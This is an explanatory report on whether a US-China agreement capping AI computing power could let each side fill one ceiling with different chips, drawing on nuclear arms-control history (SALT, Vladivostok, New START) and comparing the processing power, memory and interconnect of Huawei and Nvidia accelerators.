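# Freedom to Mix: Letting China and the United States Compose Different AI Chip Fleets Under One Ceiling

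## AI chips, national fleets and ceilings on computing power

Freedom to mix is a term from nuclear arms control for a treaty right to choose the composition of one's own forces within an agreed total. For example, two states accept the same ceiling on their missiles and bombers, and each decides how many of each type to keep. The same arrangement could in principle apply to computing power, one of the main inputs to advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China hold very different stocks of AI chips, and several groups of researchers have drafted agreements under which the two countries would restrict computing power. Such an agreement could set one ceiling for each country and let each choose its own chips. China might fill its allowance with many weaker chips, and the United States with fewer, stronger ones.

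Whether the two sides would then hold the same thing depends on what the ceiling adds up, and on how the chips work.

### Accelerators

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that trains and runs AI models by doing many calculations in parallel, mostly multiplication and addition. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Huawei's Ascend series is China's main domestic line. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

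An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To train one, developers pass data through the weights, have the chips work out how far the output missed, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this a huge number of times. Running a model, called inference, leaves the weights fixed while the chips pass a user's request through them to produce an answer. Both jobs involve doing arithmetic, keeping numbers close to where the arithmetic happens, and moving numbers between chips. The chip properties that matter are therefore processing power, high-bandwidth memory and interconnect. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers to test these same properties when judging how a chip will perform on real work.

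### Processing power

Chip speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) a chip completes per second. The speed depends on the precision of the numbers, which can be 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits long. As a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed, so a seller could make a chip look twice as fast by quoting its speed at half the precision.

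Total processing performance, or TPP, removes most of that ambiguity by multiplying the speed by the bit length. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which accounts for the 2. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most of the field treats as its yardstick, does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and the product hardly changes.

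Processing power largely determines how long training takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would take about 128 years to do this, and 10,000 of them, perfectly coordinated, would take just under five days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so both figures are lower bounds.

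### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory packaged beside the processor. Its capacity, measured in gigabytes, is how much data it can hold, and its bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second, is how fast the processor can read from it and write to it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a worked example of running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with about a trillion weights, on a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack that links 72 chips. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the model alone takes seven H100s. Each conversation also needs memory, because the chips keep a running record of the text so far to avoid recomputing it. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), that record is about 280 MB. Memory capacity thus limits how large a model a group of chips can hold, how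 many users it can serve at once, and how long their conversations can grow.

Memory bandwidth matters most when the model is generating its answer. The chips process all the tokens in a prompt together, so one pass over the weights in memory serves thousands of tokens. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass over the weights and the record of the conversation. Epoch AI's formulas can be used to estimate the time this takes for 100 users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Reading the prompts takes the rack about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and one millisecond of moving data, while generating the answers takes at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 900 of moving data. A faster processor with the same memory would therefore read the prompts faster but take almost as long to generate the answers.

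Users in a batch share each pass over the weights, so moving the weights takes less time per user as the batch grows. In this example, processing speed becomes the limit again above roughly 870 simultaneous users. These calculations use rated specifications. When Epoch AI's analysts checked them against 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, they found that real systems reached about 65% of their rated processing speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also includes time lost to traffic between chips.

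Training also uses memory, because the chips have to hold both the model's weights and the intermediate results used to adjust those weights. If each chip has little memory, developers must spread the model over more chips, which increases the traffic between them.

Memory capacity and bandwidth can change independently of each other and of processing power. Nvidia's GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, has 20.7 TB of memory, up from 13.4 TB, with the same bandwidth of 576 TB per second. The H200 is a clearer example. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as essentially a memory-heavy H100, with the same processor die but six stacks of a more advanced type of memory in place of the H100's five stacks. The H200 therefore runs models better, but its TPP does not reflect the improvement.

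### Interconnect

Interconnect means the links that let many chips work on one job. Nvidia's is called NVLink, and Google's equivalent for its TPUs is called ICI (Epoch AI, *Trends in machine learning hardware*). These links connect a limited group of chips at high speed, and slower networking connects the groups across a data centre.

During training, thousands of chips each compute adjustments to the model's weights, using their own share of the data or handling their own part of the model, and they must combine the results before the next step. If the links between chips are slow, expensive processors sit idle for part of each step. When a large model runs, its weights are often spread across many chips, which must exchange data for every token.

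*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index, built for Epoch AI, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports one of the index's comparisons, which isolates the effect of the links between chips. Nvidia sells the same generation of silicon in groups of eight and in groups of 72, and Li estimates that a chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in the smaller one. That estimate is based on a model of long, many-step tasks and would differ for other kinds of work.

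Interconnect is also hard to express as a single total, unlike TPP, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, which can be added up across chips. Epoch AI, for example, publishes a running total of the memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips. A thousand chips in one hall have the same TPP and memory as they would if spread across a hundred separate buildings, but they could train a large model efficiently only in the single hall.

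### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much, analysts usually convert them into a common unit. H100-equivalents express a chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100 (TPP 15,824, 80 GB of memory), based on either processing or memory.

Most published figures compare chips by processing speed. Epoch AI's database of shipments, *AI chip sales*, converts each chip to H100s by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. On that basis, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100, but it also notes that the two chips have similar amounts of memory. So 150,000 Trainium2 chips can correctly be counted as about 100,000 H100s by processing speed or about 150,000 by memory.

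Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either processing (a TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 GB). They prefer processing as the main measure because they think memory and other properties matter less overall than the number of operations per second. That suits their aim of stopping very large training runs, which they define by the number of operations used. It works less well for a country that wants to run models for millions of users or deploy large numbers of AI agents.

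Li's index shows how wide the gap between processing power and agentic capacity can get. Nexithon Technologies quotes an estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and repeatedly processes a growing record of its earlier steps. The GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. A stock of GB300s could therefore do ten times as much agentic work as a stock of H100s with the same processing power. These are modelled figures for one type of work, and the factor of ten should not be applied to training. The gap is also growing across the world's chips. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in processing power, so each unit of processing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work by the end of the year.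 A ceiling set in H100-equivalents of processing power would loosen at that rate even if no one amended it.

### Fleets, ceilings and sublimits

A state's fleet is all the accelerators that count against its ceiling, whoever owns them. Most American chips belong to private companies, so a fleet is an accounting total that no single party controls. The American fleet is much larger than the Chinese one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

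An aggregate ceiling is a single limit on the total of everything counted, whatever its type. For a ceiling in TPP, the total is the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's TPP, summed across all types. A ceiling of 1.58 billion TPP would allow about 100,000 H100s, about 400,000 chips a quarter as powerful, or any mix of the two within that total.

American export law has included a small-scale version of such a sum. Under *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter could send a single buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year, equal to 1,700 H100s or any mix of eligible chips with the same total. The limit applied to a buyer's yearly imports, not to a country's total holdings. The exception was part of the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The Commerce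 Department has since announced the rescission of that rule, which Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) also mentions.

A sublimit is a tighter limit on one part or property of what the aggregate ceiling covers, such as the number of chips above a certain strength or the fleet's total memory bandwidth. Export law has similar limits for single chips. A January 2026 rule (BIS 2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that each has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. A chip with modest processing power but very fast memory does not qualify. The officials who wrote the rule evidently did not consider TPP alone an adequate measure of what a chip can do. The rule also caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half of that product's shipments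 to customers in the United States, measured in TPP. This limits how much of each product China can buy, but not its total stock of chips, which includes those it makes itself.

An agreement that sets the same ceiling for two states must also settle whether they may fill it with different chips and, if so, what else to limit. If the ceiling is in TPP and there are no sublimits, each state has a reason to choose the chips that offer the most of what TPP leaves out, such as memory. A state that cannot make or buy chips with good memory would have less room to do this, so the equal ceiling would be worth less to it.

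As of December 2026, no ceiling on computing power binds the United States or China, and agreements to set one exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals that go into detail on enforcement and found that only two would cap chip production. One of the two is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its best-known numerical limits apply to training runs, which it would prohibit above 10²⁴ operations, and to clusters outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

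Nobody appears to have proposed a freedom-to-mix clause for AI chips by name. The case for or against one has to draw on the nuclear treaties, whose negotiators argued for decades over how to count different kinds of weapons under one limit, and on engineers' measurements of the chips.

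## What freedom to mix means in arms control

The three main ways to deliver long-range nuclear weapons are land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union never held the three in the same proportions, so a treaty between them had to either prescribe the proportions or let each side choose its own. American officials anticipated this issue before talks began. Gerard Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), a study he sent to the White House as head of the US arms control agency, had a section on the "flexibility to alter the mix" of fixed and mobile weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress, uses similar wording, crediting the two most recent treaties with giving each nation "the freedom to mix their forces as they see fit".

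### Four versions of the clause

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and settled the outline of a treaty to run until the end of 1985. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, a diplomatic note that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador that December, records the terms. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers combined) and would be "free to determine the composition of the aggregate". But neither side could build new land-based ICBM launchers, and each could put MIRVs, which are several warheads on one missile that fly to separate targets, on no more than 1,320 missiles of its choice.

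SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, turned the outline into a treaty. It set the same total of 2,400, dropping to 2,250 from January 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Article III(3) gives each party "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates", subject to the rest of the treaty, including the sublimits that Articles IV and V set on particular kinds of missile and bomber. Article V repeats the right to choose within its own sublimits. The United States never ratified SALT II. Both sides nonetheless kept to its limits until 1986, according to *The Future of Strategic Arms Control* (Pifer, 2018), a survey by a former American diplomat.

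The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 gave the parties the most freedom to mix. Article I, in the text Outlook India printed, required each side to cut its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012 and let each "determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces. The treaty had no sublimits and, as Pifer points out, no agreed definitions, counting rules or verification.

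New START replaced it in February 2011. Article II, in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, sets three ceilings for each side: 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads on them; and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Paragraph 2 gives each party the right to determine the composition and structure of its strategic arms. The two countries chose different mixes. Pifer's figures for February 2018, when the limits took full effect, show the United States with 1,350 counted warheads on 652 missiles and bombers, and Russia with 1,444 on 527. Russia thus had about 2.7 counted warheads per missile or bomber, and the United States about 2.1.

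New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used its single five-year extension, and Russia had stopped following its rules on inspections and data exchanges in early 2023, as the Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START Treaty* (2025) recounts. The United States then did the same. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argued against accepting, because the United States would soon face two rivals with nuclear arsenals as large as its own and could not check whether Russia was complying. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not accepted the offer and wanted a better agreement that included China.

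The two countries therefore have no bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades, as *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman who expected any replacement to take a long time to negotiate. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik published *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), which reported that Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, though that is some way short of a new ceiling.

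### What the clause is not

Freedom to mix lets each side decide which weapons make up its total. A treaty can include this freedom or equal totals without the other. For example, a treaty that allowed each side exactly 1,000 ICBMs, 700 SLBMs and 300 bombers would set equal totals but give neither side any choice of mix. A treaty could also give one side a larger total and let both choose their own mix.

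A treaty can instead set unequal totals that offset each other, giving one side more missiles, for example, and the other more missiles with MIRVs. Neither side may then copy the other. Under freedom to mix, both sides have the same rights, any differences come from what each chooses to build, and either can change its mind later. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency in 1974, described a scheme partway between the two as "equal rights unequally exercised". In a variant that Ford and Kissinger discussed, each side could choose more missiles and fewer MIRVs, or the reverse, but not more of both. A chip treaty on that model would let each country choose between a larger allowance of processing power and a larger allowance of fast memory.

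The 1972 Interim Agreement allowed a swap that resembled freedom to mix, but only in one direction. At the time, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, some of them much larger, while the United States led in warheads and long-range bombers. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes how hard it was to equate one kind of weapon with another. The agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts these at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction.

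A protocol then let each side add submarine launchers if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 by giving up 210 old ICBM or submarine launchers. Neither side could trade submarine launchers for new land-based missiles. A full swap left the American total at 1,710 and, if all the Soviet replacements came from land, the Soviet total at 2,358. The rule therefore pushed both forces towards submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, and left the Soviet Union with its larger number of launchers.

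A counting rule sets which weapons count toward a ceiling and for how much. Freedom to mix applies to the numbers that rule produces, so a rule that undercounts one type of weapon makes the right more valuable to the side that has many of them. Under START, the 1991 treaty that New START succeeded, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Moscow Treaty had no counting rule, and under its shared ceiling the United States counted the bomber weapons it stored near its aircraft while Russia counted no bomber weapons. In a chip treaty, a ceiling in TPP would act as a counting rule that undercounts memory-heavy chips such as the H200.

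The right to choose can also make weapons harder to count. The Soviet draft of the Vladivostok note let each side decide "the types and numbers" of its missiles with MIRVs. Nobody could see from outside a silo how many warheads a missile carried, so the Americans meant to count by type. If a type of missile had MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal warned Kissinger that the Soviet wording might be an attempt to weaken this rule. He advised accepting the wording only with whatever extra constraints verification required.

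### The options of October 1974

Seven weeks before Vladivostok, Ford's National Security Council met to discuss what to offer. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached roughly comparable strength with very different technology, so the talking points and minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSC Meeting, 10/7/1974* (1974) are the nuclear record's closest parallel to the problem of unlike chip fleets.

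The United States was good at making things small. It put several accurate warheads on fairly light missiles, had far better submarine missiles, and was the only one of the two with a modern bomber programme. The Soviet Union built much bigger land missiles. In the words of Kissinger's talking points, it made up "in size and brute force" for what it lacked in sophistication. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, thought Soviet computers were so backward that they might use up a submarine missile's whole payload once the Soviets tried to put MIRVs on it. Soviet missiles had a total throw-weight (the payload they could lift, including warheads and guidance) of about 14 million pounds, compared with about 4.5 million for American missiles.

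The Americans planned a force of about 2,000 missiles and bombers for the 1980s. They expected the Soviets to plan for about 2,500, made up of 1,400 ICBMs, 950 SLBMs and 150 bombers. The council had three main options.

| Option | Total missiles and bombers | Further limits | Effect on the United States | Effect on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal aggregates | 2,000 each | None | Retire older bombers and submarine missiles | Cut about 500 |
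| Equal aggregates and throw-weight | 2,000 each | 6 million pounds of missile throw-weight each | Almost none | Scrap nearly all existing heavy ICBMs, deploy about 400 of a possible 1,030 new medium ones, and cut SLBMs by more than 170 |
| Balanced advantages | US 2,000, Soviet Union 2,200 | MIRVed missiles: US 1,350, Soviet Union 1,050. Heavy bombers and heavy ICBMs together: 250 each | Planned programmes continue | Retire about 250 and choose between heavy bombers and heavy ICBMs |

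The bare equal total was simple and easy to check, and it gave each side the most freedom. Kissinger expected the Soviets to object that it ignored American aircraft based in Europe and Asia within reach of Soviet territory, the nuclear forces of America's allies, and the Soviet need to deter China as well. The Americans also worried that, with no limit on MIRVs or throw-weight, the Soviets could fill their 2,000 with large missiles and later load them with many warheads, and the United States might have to build up in response. Kissinger also thought that dropping the MIRV limits Washington had sought for a year and a half would convince Moscow that the Americans planned to put MIRVs on everything.

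Adding an equal limit on throw-weight, which the Soviets had in abundance, would have closed that gap, but almost all of the burden would have fallen on them. The newer Soviet medium missiles had about 7,000 pounds of throw-weight each, so a limit of 6 million pounds would have allowed about 850 of them. To have that many, the Soviets would have had to give up all their heavy missiles and all their submarine missiles. With the planned 150 bombers, they would have had about 1,000 delivery vehicles, half the number the treaty allowed. To reach 2,000, they would have had to design a new force of smaller missiles. A variant that capped only the throw-weight of missiles with MIRVs, at 4 million pounds, would also have constrained the Soviets more, allowing them about 700 such missiles and the United States 1,286.

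Balanced advantages gave up on equality in any single measure. The Soviets would get 200 more vehicles than the Americans, which Washington could treat as an answer to the complaint about American aircraft overseas. The Americans would get 300 more missiles with MIRVs to make up for Soviet throw-weight. The Soviets could still divide their 1,050 MIRVed missiles between land and sea as they chose. Kissinger's own paper listed the drawbacks. If the agreement lapsed, the Soviets would start ahead in numbers. They could also concentrate their MIRVs on the heaviest missiles and keep the potential for a breakout later in the 1980s.

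Schlesinger argued for equal totals, telling Ford that Congress would not support unequal ones and citing the Jackson Amendment, which required equal numbers. According to the Defense Department's official history, he also wanted the talks to redress the American disadvantage in throw-weight. Ford asked him what use a right to more weapons was if the United States had no programme to build them and Congress might not pay for one. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would last 11 years and that a future government might want the numbers. A Chinese negotiator could ask the same question about a right to hold advanced chips that China can neither make nor buy.

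### Why Moscow refused limits on design

Kissinger's talking points describe Soviet leaders as "adamantly opposed" to anything like a sublimit on their ICBMs with MIRVs, because they rejected "our dictating to them how they configure their forces". A proposal Kissinger had taken to Moscow that March helps explain why. He had offered equal throw-weight for ICBMs with MIRVs and no limits on submarine missiles with MIRVs, where the Americans were far ahead. Brezhnev replied that the United States wanted to constrain the technology the Soviets were good at and leave alone the technology the Americans were good at.

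Another factor was that the Americans could meet a throw-weight limit without changing anything, while the Soviets would have had to scrap missiles they were about to deploy and design replacements in the field where they were weakest. Kissinger told the council that Moscow would not accept proposals that left American programmes almost untouched and cut deeply into Soviet ones. Limits on AI chips could likewise favour either side. A limit on the number of chips would mainly constrain a country with many weak ones, and a limit on fast memory would mainly constrain the United States.

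Moscow's refusal was not absolute, though. It had already accepted limits on heavy ICBMs in 1972, and by 1979 it had agreed to SALT II's sublimits. Most of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from American officials describing an opponent's position to their own president.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Vladivostok talks is a more direct record, since it includes what the Soviet leaders said. Ford opened with a compromise in which the United States would stay at 2,200 vehicles until the end of 1983 while the Soviets had 2,400, and the Americans would keep a lead in MIRVs until then. Brezhnev asked whether both differences could last for the whole agreement. Kissinger answered that he would prefer this on strategic grounds but that American politics ruled it out, and Ford agreed on both points. After a break, Brezhnev instead offered full equality, with 2,400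 vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side.

Kissinger asked whether any other restrictions would apply. The two sides had earlier discussed sublimits of 250 B-1 bombers, 288 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. The note-taker recorded that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, prompted Brezhnev that there should be "complete freedom to mix". Brezhnev then offered it for land and submarine launchers but held back on aircraft, saying that a bomber with one missile is different from a bomber with six. Ford said it was very hard for him to accept no limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs, and asked in return for no limit on what bombers could carry.

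So the side with the cruder technology asked for freedom to mix, and the Americans accepted it once equal totals gave Ford a deal he could defend at home. Each side was in effect agreeing not to restrict the other's main advantage. The parallel with China is limited, because the Soviet Union in 1974 had more launchers than the United States and more than three times the missile throw-weight, whereas China has bought or built only a small fraction of the computing power that the United States has. An equal total at the 1974 levels would have made the Soviets cut, but an equal chip ceiling would either make the United States cut or be so high that China could not reach it for years.

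### One limit on every warhead

All the ceilings described so far covered strategic weapons, which can reach the other country's homeland. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi explain that nuclear weapons without the range to do so from where they are deployed are generally called nonstrategic. The Cold War treaties on strategic arms, and later New START, left out these weapons and spare warheads in storage, so each side held whatever it thought it needed. The distinction matters here because one country is strong in strategic weapons and the other in nonstrategic ones.

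Russia has roughly 2,000 nonstrategic weapons, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, and Weaver puts its advantage over the United States in these weapons at about ten to one. The United States has led in deployed strategic missiles and bombers, and in room to load more warheads onto them. In 2018 its Trident submarine missiles carried an average of four or five warheads each and could carry up to eight. Despite these differences, the two stockpiles were about the same size overall, at 3,800 to 4,500 warheads each by Pifer's figures.

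The share of each country's stockpile that New START covered was disputed. American officials put it at 92% for the United States and 45% for Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Officials Give Confusing Comparisons Of US And Russian Nuclear Forces* (2020) could not reproduce these figures, since the treaty's 1,550 warheads would be only 41% of the American stockpile. The same 1,550 is about 36% of the 4,310 warheads the federation estimated Russia had. By those estimates, the treaty did not cover most of the warheads on either side.

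When Barack Obama signed New START in 2010, he called for further talks on all American and Russian nuclear weapons. Some of his officials had in mind a single limit on all warheads, perhaps with a sublimit on deployed strategic ones. In a version Pifer later worked out, each side could have at most 2,000 warheads, of which at most 1,000 could be deployed strategic warheads, and would choose its own mix of stored strategic and nonstrategic warheads for the rest.

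The United States could fill its second thousand with stored warheads for its missiles, and Russia could fill its own with short-range, or nonstrategic, weapons. Russia would have to give up at least half its nonstrategic weapons if it also kept 1,000 deployed strategic warheads. The United States would have to give up much of the reserve it could load onto missiles in a crisis. Each warhead would count as one, whatever its range or power, so negotiators would have to accept a short-range weapon near NATO's borders as equal to a spare missile warhead in an American depot. Inspectors would also have to count warheads in storage, which no earlier treaty had required. Pifer expected Russia to ask for a further concession, and suggested lowering the limit on deployed missiles and bombers from 700 to 500 or 550, since the United States had about 130 more of them than Russia.

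Russian officials declined to negotiate, saying that American missile defences, precise long-range conventional weapons and other countries' nuclear forces had to be addressed first. Later they said that any new talks should include other nuclear states. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* attributes the delay partly to the same deadlock, with Washington pressing for limits on nonstrategic weapons and Moscow for limits on missile defence.

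Moscow came closest to a limit on all warheads in October 2020. The first Trump administration wanted a treaty that covered China and every type of Russian nuclear weapon. The Moscow Times' *Russia Offers U.S. One-Year Freeze on Nuclear Warhead Numbers* (2020) reported that the Russian foreign ministry was ready to freeze both sides' warhead numbers for one year in return for a one-year extension of New START. The freeze would have let Russia keep its lead in nonstrategic weapons. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* records that the talks failed. In February 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended New START unchanged. By 2025 the Deep Cuts Commission still considered a verifiable limit on all warheads a logical next step but found little interest in Moscow.

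The Russian position resembles Brezhnev's complaint of 1974. A limit on all warheads would have covered the category where Russia leads but not missile defences and conventional strike weapons, which worried Moscow more and which freedom to choose among warheads did not address.

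## The Chinese and American chip fleets

Nobody can describe the Chinese and American chip fleets as confidently as Kissinger's staff could tell Ford in 1974 roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how much they could lift. Makers publish chip specifications, but researchers have to estimate how many chips each country holds from company accounts, supply-chain reports and guesses about smuggling.

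### What each chip can do

Huawei's main chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its 2026 line, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR went into mass production early in the year, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The H200 is the strongest Nvidia chip that the US government has cleared for sale to China. The B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation, and Rubin is newer still. Google Cloud and several other providers had Rubin racks by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

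| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips in one linked system | GB per 1,000 TPP | GB/s per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 384 | 10.2 | 256 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | up to 8,192 (planned) | 16.0 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | up to 8,192 (planned) | 18.0 | 500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.9 | 8 | 8.9 | 309 |
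| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8 | 72 | 5.3 | 148 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | 72 | 2.1 | 157 |

The memory figures come from the makers. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The product on sale is slightly weaker than the one he announced. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the card Huawei sells with the 950PR has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth.

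The TPP column is based on rated speeds. An Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Huawei's 384-chip system at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 12,500 TPP for each 910C. The Rubin figure is inferred from Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 will reach about 17.5 to 1 next year.

The B300's TPP depends on the precision used to calculate it. Its 4-bit speed gives 54,000, but its 8-bit speed, about 2.5 times the H100's, gives only about 40,000. A treaty that set a ceiling in TPP would have to specify which precision to use.

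Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is rated to do about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than Huawei's own 910C. Many of the processor dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, whose best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Rubin. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies to get more working chips out of each wafer, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

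Power figures are less complete. TrendForce gives 600 watts for Huawei's 950PR card, and TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* gives the same for the card version of the H200. The H200 therefore delivers about twice the TPP for the same power. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A country that filled its ceiling with weaker chips would need far more electricity for the same total.

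Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis calculated that CloudMatrix has almost twice the rack's processing power, 3.6 times its memory and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth.

Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system is harder to compare with Nvidia's racks. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's system has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data slows down as it moves between racks and again between pods. Huawei does not publish measurements of how much it slows.

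### Memory per chip and per unit of processing

People who call China's chips "HBM-poor" may mean that each chip has little memory, that each chip has little memory relative to its computing power, or that China as a whole can obtain little HBM.

The description is fair when individual chips are compared with current American products. The 950DT has half the memory of a B300 or a Rubin, half the bandwidth of the B300 and less than a fifth of Rubin's. It has about the same amount of memory as the older H200 and a little less bandwidth.

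The 950PR probably has no true HBM. Huawei describes its memory as in-house HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. Slower memory would explain why the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for reading prompts, which depends less on bandwidth than generating answers does, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

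The description is wrong when memory is measured per unit of processing. For every 1,000 TPP, the 950DT has 18 GB of memory, twice as much as the H200, more than three times as much as the B300 and nearly nine times as much as Rubin. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have only 96 GB, but that is still 12 GB per 1,000 TPP, more than any of the three Nvidia chips. Even the 910C has slightly more memory per 1,000 TPP than the H200.

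The ranking by bandwidth is less lopsided. The 950DT leads by a wide margin. The 950PR is well behind the H200 but ahead of Rubin. It is ahead of the B300 if the B300's TPP is the 4-bit figure, and level with it if the TPP is the 8-bit figure.

Huawei's chips look rich in memory by this measure because their processors are weak. American export rules have pushed the rest of China's fleet in the same direction. After the United States tightened its limits on processing power in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H200's processing power but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts China's chips from every source, estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s.

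The H20s equal about 224,000 H100s by processing power and about 1.8 million by memory capacity. The memory figure is based on about 96 GB per H20, which TrendForce's comparison with the 950PR implies.

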